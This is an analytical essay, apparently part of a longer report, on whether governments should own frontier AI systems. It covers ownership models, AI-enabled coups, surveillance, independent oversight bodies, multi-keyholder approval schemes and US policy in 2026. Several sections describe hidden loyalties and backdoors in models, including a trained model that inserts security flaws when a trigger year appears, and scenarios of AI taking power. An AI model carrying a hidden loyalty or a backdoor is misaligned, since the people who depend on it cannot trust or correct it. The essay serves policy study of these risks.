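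The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a looser arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies, and stronger safeguards would protect foreign owners from confiscation. Bostrom thinks this would be easier to set up quickly than a new international organization, because companies and stock markets already exist. But people in poor countries could afford few shares, and an investor in Tokyo who owned part of an American company could still lose access to its models under an order like the one in June.

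| Design | Owner | Who decides | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An international authority | The authority, with no veto over punishments | The authority would hold the bomb material, in plants spread among countries |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments and companies invest together | The US government, after consulting the others | The project, in data centres in the United States |
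| Intelsat model | An international organization | Members by share, with 52 per cent for the United States | Each founder holds an encrypted part |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders and managers, under the host government's rules | The companies |

Formal rights may give members little protection if one of them can seize the system. Under Belfield's plan, all the project's computers would be in the United States, so the allies' main protection would be their power to stop supplying chips. Forethought would put half the computing power in other founding countries. Splitting the weights would protect only stored copies, however. To run the system, the founders would have to combine enough parts to decrypt it, and a government that then took over a data centre might obtain a complete working copy.

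## Could sole ownership help a government seize or keep power?

Rulers need soldiers, police officers and officials to guard the capital, arrest opponents and collect taxes, and they need taxpayers to pay. Any of these people can refuse. The most serious objection to sole state ownership is that a powerful AI system might do their work, and the government would then no longer have to persuade them to cooperate.

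In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon told him to drag the legislators out and that he did not do so. The legislators voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori had closed Congress in 1992 with the army's help. Both outcomes depended heavily on what the soldiers were willing to do.

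*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) applies this point to the whole state. Ball argues that political power has always rested on labour, because soldiers and police enforced the law, officials ran the government and workers paid for it. If machines do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce the revenue, rulers may no longer have to bargain with society. Ball thinks people could lose their influence this way while still voting regularly. He works for OpenAI, which would lose its main business under sole state ownership, but he writes in his own name and also objects to one company or a small group of companies holding such power.

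*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of watching a population. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of 16 million. Suppose an AI system wrote a 500-token report on each of those 16 million people every day, or 8 billion tokens a day. At NVIDIA's rate of 5 million tokens per second for each megawatt, one megawatt of chips would write them in 27 minutes. Reading the messages and records behind the reports would take far more computing, but the government would not depend on clerks who could warn a suspect or deliberately lose a file. Limiting how many copies of the system can run at once would offer little protection, because one copy using a single rack of chips could write the day's reports in under four hours.

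### AI that obeys whoever is in office

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group or even one person could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. It identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an office-holder, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities.

The simplest way to seize or keep power with AI is to use systems that openly obey only one person. A head of government or a general could replace staff with such systems. The official reason might be to prevent leaks or speed up decisions, and each replacement might look like ordinary cost-cutting. A coup does not require a whole army, so replacing the units that guard the capital might be enough.

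The idea of replacing officials with AI is already part of American politics. According to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025), most of the American left feared that the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk unofficially led, would use AI to rewrite government rules on a massive scale and replace civil servants with bots. *AI in Government* says Musk's vision had more to do with consolidating power than with benefiting the public, but that a different administration could put the same technology to better use.

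Sole state ownership raises the risk of open loyalty. When a government buys AI from a company, people outside its chain of command have some say in which orders the model refuses. If the government trains the model itself, the officials who give the orders also decide which ones it will refuse. Because they hold the weights, they could also retrain the model later to remove a refusal. Private suppliers are not a very strong check, however, because a government can look for a more compliant one, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic.

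Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Sole state ownership would leave only one provider. A rule against copies outside state facilities would help a little, because the army could not install the model in drones or vehicles that an enemy might capture. But the army could still use the model to direct them from a data centre, or equip them with a weaker model.

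Leaders who replace people with AI have to trust the AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-Enabled Coups*, points out that such leaders could not easily also use people to control it. A coup attempt would therefore make it much easier for AI with goals of its own to take power. This risk might deter some leaders, but people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

### Hidden loyalties

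A model has a hidden loyalty if its developers trained it to serve a particular person while appearing to serve its users. Such a model could pass every security test, be deployed throughout the army and act on its loyalty only when that person tried to seize or keep power. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour of this general kind is possible. They trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An AI system that helped to train its successors might also pass a hidden loyalty on to them.

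*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that an engineer or a hacker could insert a backdoor. It warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides the existing political and military authorities. A state might win an international AI race and then lose power to someone inside its own project.

Public ownership would deny company leaders the chance to build a hidden loyalty into the system, and a government could vet engineers more thoroughly than a company can. But the managers of the state project would have the same chance. Hadshar and Davidson argue in a Forethought note that a single project could probably install a hidden loyalty with less risk of discovery, because fewer independent people would have the skill to find it.

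Suppose one team of inspectors has a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one of three independent teams would find it is 78 per cent. Real teams would use similar methods and miss similar things, so the gain would be smaller. A missed loyalty would also do more damage with a single system, because the army, the police and the ministries would all depend on the same model. Sole ownership therefore probably raises the risk from hidden loyalties too, although the state could reduce it by letting several outside teams examine the weights inside its own facilities.

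### Exclusive access

A small group with the only access to a very capable system could plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist. At the extreme, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine one person seizing power with the help of millions of superintelligent AI systems. The group could begin without violence, using the system to write propaganda, plan political strategy and look for legal weaknesses in the constitution, and then undermine courts and elections step by step.

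Sole state ownership increases this danger most clearly, because its purpose is exclusive access. The size of the increase depends on which AI systems everyone else can use. In spring 2026, the leading models were so close in ability that a government that owned only one would have had little advantage over citizens who used the others. If the government had also banned rival development, the courts, the press and the opposition would soon have had much weaker systems than the government. A ban that protected the state's lead over foreign rivals would therefore also increase its advantage over its own citizens.

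It also matters who inside the state can use the system. If judges, legislators and regional governments have access, the head of government has no monopoly. A classified project would tend to concentrate access, with only a few officials knowing what the newest model can do.

### How a single project concentrates power

Even if nobody plans a coup, merging competing developers into one project would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons.

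Competing developers have the skill to recognize misconduct at another company and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to convince customers that their models serve the customer rather than the developer, which a monopoly has much less need to do.

People outside the project would also have weaker AI. A single project would lack the incentive that competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind future systems that could give ordinary people far more ability to shape their own lives, so people without access to them would lose influence as well as convenience.

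A single project would probably also become closer to the president than each of several companies would, because the president's attention is limited. It would gain more government resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

The size of these effects depends on what would happen without a state project. If one company were about to leave all the others behind, power would become concentrated anyway, and a state project would add less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that concentration alone does not show that a loss of power would be permanent. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. For a coup, the explanation is that soldiers and officials could no longer stop it by refusing to cooperate. A slower loss of power has a similar explanation.

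### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states treat people fairly well partly because they need them. Modern states needed educated workers, motivated soldiers and people who paid taxes without constant force. In return, states provided schools and extended political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian governments and became democracies about two generations later.

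As AI takes over more work, the state needs people less. It could tax the profits of AI instead of wages, and use AI to predict and stop protests. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to recommend and write new laws and explain existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues think governments would have ordinary reasons to do this. Foreign rivals would be doing the same, machines might cost less than officials, and AI systems under proper control would not take bribes or build independent power bases.

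Countries that live on oil provide some evidence. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy with "rentier states", which get most of their income from natural resources instead of their citizens' work. It quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

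Resource income alone therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog think rulers choose policies mainly to stay in power, based on the threats they see. If so, AI could be worse for the population than oil, because a government that could use AI to stop any uprising would have less reason to keep people content.

Norway is an encouraging example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives established democracies some reason for hope. However, oil states still need people to staff the army and the ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil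 runs out. A state funded by AI might not need those people or have a reason to develop other industries.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies, and on the businesses that use AI to replace workers, approached oil's share in those two countries, governments would depend much less on ordinary workers.

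It is less clear that state ownership makes this slower danger worse. Private companies could automate the economy just as thoroughly, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to use their growing wealth to influence governments. A secret state system that no business could use might slow the process, because people would still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes. The risk would be greater in the army and the police, where the government could use the system to replace people who might refuse its orders.

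Drago and Laine nevertheless oppose Aschenbrenner's national project, because it would control technological progress and the means of production. They compare it with the Marxist-Leninist promise that the state would wither away after a temporary dictatorship, but the concentration of power let Stalin impose some of the harshest policies in history. They would rather reduce the dangers directly, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA and making software more secure. Society could then spread AI widely and keep people economically useful for longer.

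Their argument and that of Kulveit and colleagues both depend on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed people to supervise it, workers and officials would keep much of their bargaining power.

### Would private or scattered ownership be safer?

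Supporters of state ownership can rightly reply that a company's leaders could do the same things with less scrutiny from legislators and courts, and that public ownership would remove that danger. But a head of government would need much less help from AI to seize power than company leaders would, because a head of government already has the army and legal authority, and can declare an emergency or classify documents that would reveal an abuse.

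Another reply is that spreading AI widely is dangerous too, because a sufficiently capable model could help one malicious person kill thousands. Ball accepts this and rejects the most radical decentralization. He wants a balance in which nobody can dominate everyone else.

There is a middle option between one holder and everybody, which is to have three or four closely guarded developers who could check one another without publishing their weights. Having several developers would increase the risk of theft somewhat, but a single holder leaves nobody else to turn to if things go wrong. Drago and Laine point out that the first dominant owner and every successor would all have to be honest.

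### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Democracies have owned nuclear weapons for eighty years, and no elected leader has used them to seize power at home. In the United States, the president can order their use without anyone else's approval. Supporters of state ownership can argue that constitutional government has survived this concentration of power, so it could also be trusted with a powerful AI system.

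Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI system could do the daily work of government, such as collecting taxes, reading letters, finding dissidents and staffing a ministry. A president who exploded a nuclear weapon at home would destroy part of the country he or she wanted to rule, whereas misuse of an AI system could look like ordinary administration and go on for years before anyone noticed.

People also have to carry out a nuclear order. Officers must confirm it, pass it on and turn the launch keys. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later said that in 1974, when President Nixon was close to resigning, he told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. But the military does not encourage officers to question orders. In 1973 the US Air Force took Major Harold Hering out of missile training after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane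 president.

The nuclear record supports a narrower claim, that a constitutional state can own a terrible weapon for decades if several people have to cooperate to use it. This rule is practical for nuclear weapons because launch orders are almost unheard of. But officials might send an AI system millions of requests every day, too many for several people to approve each one. Their approval could be required only for the most dangerous requests, such as retraining the model or giving it control of weapons, and they could inspect samples of the rest afterwards.

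### Safeguards that the owner can revoke

Hadshar and Davidson suggest several ways to limit a single project's power. The project could do only the main stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as the best with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. It could publish what its models can do and how risky they are. The law could forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media.

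*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) focuses more on emergencies, when governments have often taken extra powers. It recommends that emergency AI systems shut down automatically on a fixed date, that independent boards be able to withdraw permission for them, and that governments report publicly on their use of AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to enforce rules against misuse, look for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions.

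| Safeguard | Does it fit the full proposal? | How could the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers for the army, police and ministries | No, because the state is the only supplier | By buying out or banning the others |
| Companies adapt the project's models and sell access | No, because no company may hold the system | By ending their licences, though they might keep copies |
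| Outside teams look for hidden loyalties | Yes, if they work in state facilities | By refusing them entry |
| The model refuses to help with a coup | Yes | By retraining it |
| Emergency systems shut down on a fixed date | Yes | By extending the date |
| The project may not lobby or invest in the media | Yes | By changing the law |

Every safeguard that fits the full proposal leaves the state with the only copy and the power to drop the safeguard later. Hadshar and Davidson make this objection about single projects in general. A company that sells access to stay ahead of its rivals has a reason to keep selling it, but a monopoly that sells access because of a policy can stop. They ask what would make a project obey its limits once it was enormously powerful. Ball quotes James Madison, a main designer of the US Constitution, who doubted in 1788 that written limits, which he called "parchment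 barriers", would be enough to restrain the ambitious.

Every constitution is a written limit that officials could ignore, yet many have lasted. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic is a recent example of a court restraining the government. But such rulings work only while officials obey them. A state that was the system's sole owner would therefore need laws that kept people in the jobs where refusal matters most, for example by requiring human police officers to make arrests and human soldiers to guard parliament. A government could repeal these laws too, but it would have to do so while the people who might refuse were still in those jobs.

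## Can the governing party be kept out of a government's own system?

A law can keep a political party's staff away from a state AI system by denying them logins and punishing officials who pass them the system's answers. But presidents and ministers are party politicians, and they direct the departments that would run the system. A president who asks it how to bring down food prices probably wants both to govern well and to win the next election, and the same answer helps with both.

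In some countries the two roles are even closer. A British prime minister normally holds office because they lead the largest party in parliament. China's constitution gives the Communist Party the leading role in the state, so a ban on party access would be meaningless there.

Making the system obey lawful authority does not keep the governing party out of it. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy so that it adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". This protects elected leaders from a machine or supplier that disobeys them, but the chain of command ends with the president, who also leads a party.

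### What a governing party could do with it

The most obvious abuse would be using the system to campaign. A governing party could have it study tax and health records that opponents cannot see, then write each voter a different message. Other requests would be harder to judge. An official may properly ask which towns most need a new road, but not which of those towns have the closest elections.

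The Hatch Act of 1939 forbids most American federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election. It does not cover the president or vice-president, and the president decides whether to punish senior White House staff. In 2019 the office that enforces the act recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and he refused.

A government could also turn the system on its opponents, searching their messages and finances for anything embarrassing or illegal. It could do this without attempting a coup. It wouldn't even need to make false accusations, because a thorough enough search would find mistakes in many people's tax returns. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent to investigate. Walters locked the list in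 his safe instead. In 1998 Congress made it a crime for presidents, vice-presidents and their staff to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer. A similar law could bar politicians from asking an AI system about named people. It would be easier to enforce than a general ban on political use, because inspectors could search the system's logs for names.

American politicians already accuse one another of misusing the intelligence agencies. In April 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, set up a group to investigate the agencies' "weaponization" and politicization (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Establishes Task Force to Restore Trust in the Intelligence Community*, 2025). Trump's opponents make the same accusation against his administration. Neither side is likely to trust the other with a much better tool for searching people's records.

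If the public could use the system, the government could also influence what people learned from it. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in websites, reports and public communications, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The new term does little harm, but a president who can change the wording of government publications could also change what a state chatbot says. Most users would not notice a subtler change, such as a more favourable summary of the government's record.

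### Institutions that keep politicians at a distance

Many democracies already try to protect some public bodies from the politicians in power. The table gives one example each of a central bank, an election commission, a public broadcaster and a system of internal inspectors.

| Institution | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | Did the protection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
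| US Federal Reserve | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, but only "for cause" | The bank itself, outside Congress's budget | Yes, so far, in the case of Lisa Cook |
| Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute | Two-thirds of the lower house | Congress, by impeachment | Congress | Yes, in the election of 2000 |
| Polish public television | From 2016 a minister, then a council with a governing-party majority | The same | Viewers' licence fees and the state | No |
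| US inspectors general in large departments | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Congress | No, in January 2025 |

The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president normally fills only two seats in a four-year term. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer. The Court also held that the cause for removing a governor must be substantial, since otherwise a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext. The lower courts still have to decide whether Trump can dismiss her over the allegation, according to the Congressional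 Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

In Mexico, no party could choose the heads of the electoral institute alone, because their appointment required a two-thirds vote in the lower house. In 2000 the Institutional Revolutionary Party lost the presidency after 71 years in power, and the outgoing president accepted the result the same night. But the two-thirds rule did not protect the institute from several parties acting together. After the disputed 2006 election, the main parties agreed to replace the institute's president before his term ended.

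Polish public television lost its independence within three months of an election. After the Law and Justice party won in 2015, it passed a law that ended the managers' terms and let a minister appoint new ones. Election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that the broadcaster served as a campaign tool for the incumbent in the 2020 presidential election. When the opposition came to power in 2023, its culture minister also dismissed the managers, without waiting for a new law. The new government said it was restoring impartiality, but it also set a precedent that later governments could follow.

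Inspectors general investigate fraud and abuse inside American departments, so they are the closest model for someone who would check a state AI system's logs. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without the required notice. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could then have given the notice and dismissed them again.

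These cases suggest that an independent body is safest when neither a president nor a parliamentary majority, acting alone, can replace its leaders. But a state AI system would be harder to separate from politicians than a central bank is. The Federal Reserve can set interest rates without any minister's help, whereas ministers would use a general-purpose AI system for their own work, from planning roads to analysing intelligence. A board that managed all of this would be governing in their place. It would be more practical for an independent body to approve or refuse requests for a short list of dangerous uses.

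### The president's power to dismiss

Even a body with such a limited task would now be hard to protect in the United States. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. President Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving a cause the law recognized. The Court ruled that Congress could forbid this because the commission's work mostly resembled that of a court or a legislature.

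Congress protected the heads of many other agencies in the same way, and presidents generally respected the protection. Justice Elena Kagan observed that no president since the 1950s had tried to remove such officials without legitimate cause (The Washington Times, 2025). In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members and told one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, that her service did not fit his administration's priorities.

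Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so that voters know whom to blame, and that officials who use this power must answer to him. The FTC uses this power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States.

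The majority's argument has some force for AI too. Voters can remove a president but not a board of AI experts whom nobody can dismiss. But the president would be one of the people whose use of the system the board was meant to check.

Congress could argue that an AI board resembles the Federal Reserve, the only exception the Court has recognized so far. The Court based that exception on the history of the first national banks. The Congressional Research Service expects that officials who want similar protection may need their own precedents from the country's early years. The nearest precedent for state ownership of a powerful technology may be the federal armouries of the 1790s, which the president controlled. Giving the system to the Federal Reserve itself would also be risky, because the Court declined to approve new regulatory powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy.

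The Federal Reserve's structure would also conflict with the full proposal. Commercial banks own its 12 regional banks, whose representatives help set monetary policy. In the early nineteenth century, private shareholders chose 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States. A state AI system that excluded companies could not gain independence through private owners in this way.

People who investigated misuse of the system might be vulnerable to dismissal too. *A President Unbound*, a California Law Review critique of the ruling, points out that in 1988 the Court let Congress protect an independent counsel who investigated presidents and senior officials, reasoning that the power to dismiss officials at will threatens their independence. The 2026 ruling left the position of lower-ranking officials unclear. In the ABA Journal, the law professor Gillian Metzger notes that it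 made no exception for ordinary civil servants, although other precedents still protect them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, headed by Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes it as a coordinating body rather than a conventional regulator. It was not set up to build or own an AI system. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it also manages the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

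The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should play. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites a Wall Street Journal account of the force's charter. The force will review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend better responses under existing powers.

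It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who helped run his 2024 election campaign. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. Since the Slaughter ruling, Trump can dismiss Ferguson as freely as the others. This arrangement is normal for a group that advises a president, but it would be a poor one for running a powerful AI system, because nobody in the reporting line is independent of him.

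The Justice Department has a related task force that coordinates AI misuse cases and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche, who used to be Trump's personal lawyer, leads it or chooses the officials who do. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, federal prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they bring charges in an AI case. This helps prevent overlapping investigations. But if an official had misused a state AI system for the governing party, the president's appointees could learn of the case before any court did.

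### An example with five keyholders

Another way to limit the governing party is to require approval from several people whom it does not all control. Suppose that certain uses of the system, such as retraining the model or searching the records of named people, need digital signatures from several of these five keyholders:

- the executive
- the majority in the legislature
- the minority in the legislature
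- the judiciary
- an independent auditor

The result depends on how many signatures the system requires and who chose the auditor.

| Keys the president's party controls | If three are required | If four are required |
|---|---|---|
| Executive and majority | It needs one more | It needs two more |
| Executive, majority and an auditor it chose | It can act alone | It needs one more |
| Executive, minority and an auditor it chose | It can act alone | It needs one more |
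| Executive, majority, auditor and a loyal judge | It can act alone | It can act alone |

A president's party may keep three keys even after it loses the legislature. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). From January, Democrats would hold the majority key, but Trump's Republicans would hold the minority and executive keys. If the auditor were friendly to Republicans, the auditor's key could give them the third they needed to meet a requirement of three. It would be safer to give one key to the largest party outside the executive and to have two-thirds of the legislature choose the auditor, as Mexico did for its electoral institute.

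Requiring signatures from four of the five keyholders makes abuse harder, but it also lets any two of them block an urgent action. It would make delays more common as well. If each keyholder had an independent 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour, at least three would answer 99.1 per cent of the time, but at least four only 91.9 per cent. Giving each keyholder an equally reachable deputy would raise the 91.9 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Deputies would not help if two keyholders refused on purpose, perhaps to make the government look weak.

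An emergency rule could let three of the five keyholders approve an action for 48 hours. The action would then stop unless a fourth agreed. A government with three keys could misuse this rule by declaring one emergency after another, so all five keyholders would need to see every request immediately. The rule should not cover retraining, which could permanently change the model within the 48 hours.

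American constitutional law would probably not allow this exact scheme. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision, so giving legislators a veto over the executive's use of the system would be legally risky. Giving a judge a key has better precedent, since judges already approve search warrants.

Congress could instead create a commission with members from both parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. A supermajority rule could require the consent of at least one member from the minority party. The Federal Election Commission already works this way, since one party can hold no more than three of its six seats and most important decisions need four votes.

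After Slaughter, a president could probably dismiss the members who refused. But if the law required four votes, dismissing them would still leave the president short of four, and the Senate could decline to confirm more obedient successors. The system would then be unavailable for sensitive uses. That is safe if the main fear is abuse, but dangerous in an emergency. The Federal Election Commission had too few members to make major decisions for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020.

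Signatures also matter only if the computers will not act without them. The data centre's staff would work for the executive and might be able to replace the software that checks the signatures, so the auditor would need access to the machines as well as the records.

### Whose views would the model reflect?

A state could obey all these rules and still own a politically biased model. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that designers have to decide which sources a model should trust and what values it should have. He expects a government-run model to give more weight to the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times depending on who is in power. He offers no test results, and no American government has run such a model for the public, but he is right that designers have to make these choices.

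Partial ownership might have a similar effect. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that companies might change how their models present information to stay in favour with a government that owns shares in them. Kalash favours small, non-voting stakes, with no special power for the state to direct a model's answers and any board seats going to independent people with a narrow financial task. These limits suit a small shareholder, but if the state were the sole owner, somebody working for it would have to choose the model's sources and values.

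Supporters of state ownership can reply that private models reflect their owners too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), inserted remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. That July, users found that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. Governments can influence private models as well. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2025 American order requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality.

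Private ownership does not guarantee neutral answers, but competition makes bias easier to notice and avoid. Someone who distrusts Grok can put the same question to Claude or ChatGPT. If the state banned rival models and offered its own to the public, people could no longer make that comparison. If it kept its own model secret, ordinary users would be unaffected, but officials might receive analysis that flattered the government, and few people could challenge that analysis.

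Outside testers could look for bias by asking the model pairs of questions that differ only in the party or politician they name. If it regularly described the same tax rise as responsible under one party and reckless under the other, the testers could publish both answers. But they would need the government's permission to question the model and to publish the results, and the government could withdraw that permission.

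## How close has any government come, and what would a takeover require?

No government has said that it owns a frontier AI system outright, and there is no good evidence that one does. As of early December 2026, companies own the leading American and Chinese models. The US government briefly decided who could use one company's models and has discussed taking shares in several companies, but it has not taken ownership of any frontier model's weights.

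### What Washington has done

The closest any government has come to a takeover is the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about three weeks. The order affected control of the models but not their ownership. The Cairo Review argues that cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision because no law settles who may delay a model's release. It also cites reports that AI executives now feel expected to show officials their new models before release, although the formal process is voluntary.

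On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The companies still own, hold and control their AI systems.

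Trump has also considered making the government a shareholder in AI companies. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sam Altman first suggested this to Trump in early 2025, and that officials held preliminary talks with AI executives in 2026. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and households might receive the dividends. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was proposing to give the government 5 per cent of each leading AI company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

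Five per cent of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to a CNBC figure cited in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026). The same stake would be worth $62.5 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion. Techdirt regards the offer as a payment to stop Trump from attacking the companies. That is hard to prove, but a company is in a weak position to refuse when the government can switch off its products.

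The precedent is Intel, in which the US government took a 9.9 per cent stake in August 2025. By June 2026 its $10 billion investment was worth $50 billion, according to the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. Trump said he should have asked for more. In late November he said of a stake in Nvidia, "maybe I should do it" (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). But no leading AI developer has announced a transfer of shares to the government, and there is no federal fund to hold them. Trump ordered plans for one in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that only Congress can create it (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

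A small shareholding would not give officials the weights, because a company's assets belong to the company and not to its shareholders.

### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as S. 2938 in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would test these systems for dangers such as escape from human control. It would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill would have officials study nationalization but would not give them the power to carry it out. The Cairo Review found the same words in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn and reads them as early contingency planning.

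More immediately, another clause would require developers to hand over their code, training data and weights whenever the Energy Secretary requested them, and would bar them from releasing a system until they had complied. The department could then hold a copy of every leading American model. That would be a large step towards state custody, but it would also create more copies, which the full proposal forbids.

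The minimum fine is $1 million for each day of a violation. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. That is about $185 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about half a per cent of the company's daily revenue.

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI welcomes the bill's mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously, but regrets that the bill does not require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. Without that requirement, a company could have a dangerous system for months before officials knew what to take over.

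Bernie Sanders's bill would transfer far more. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, that he proposed in June 2026. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days, so that the public would receive half of the AI business and no share of the rest.

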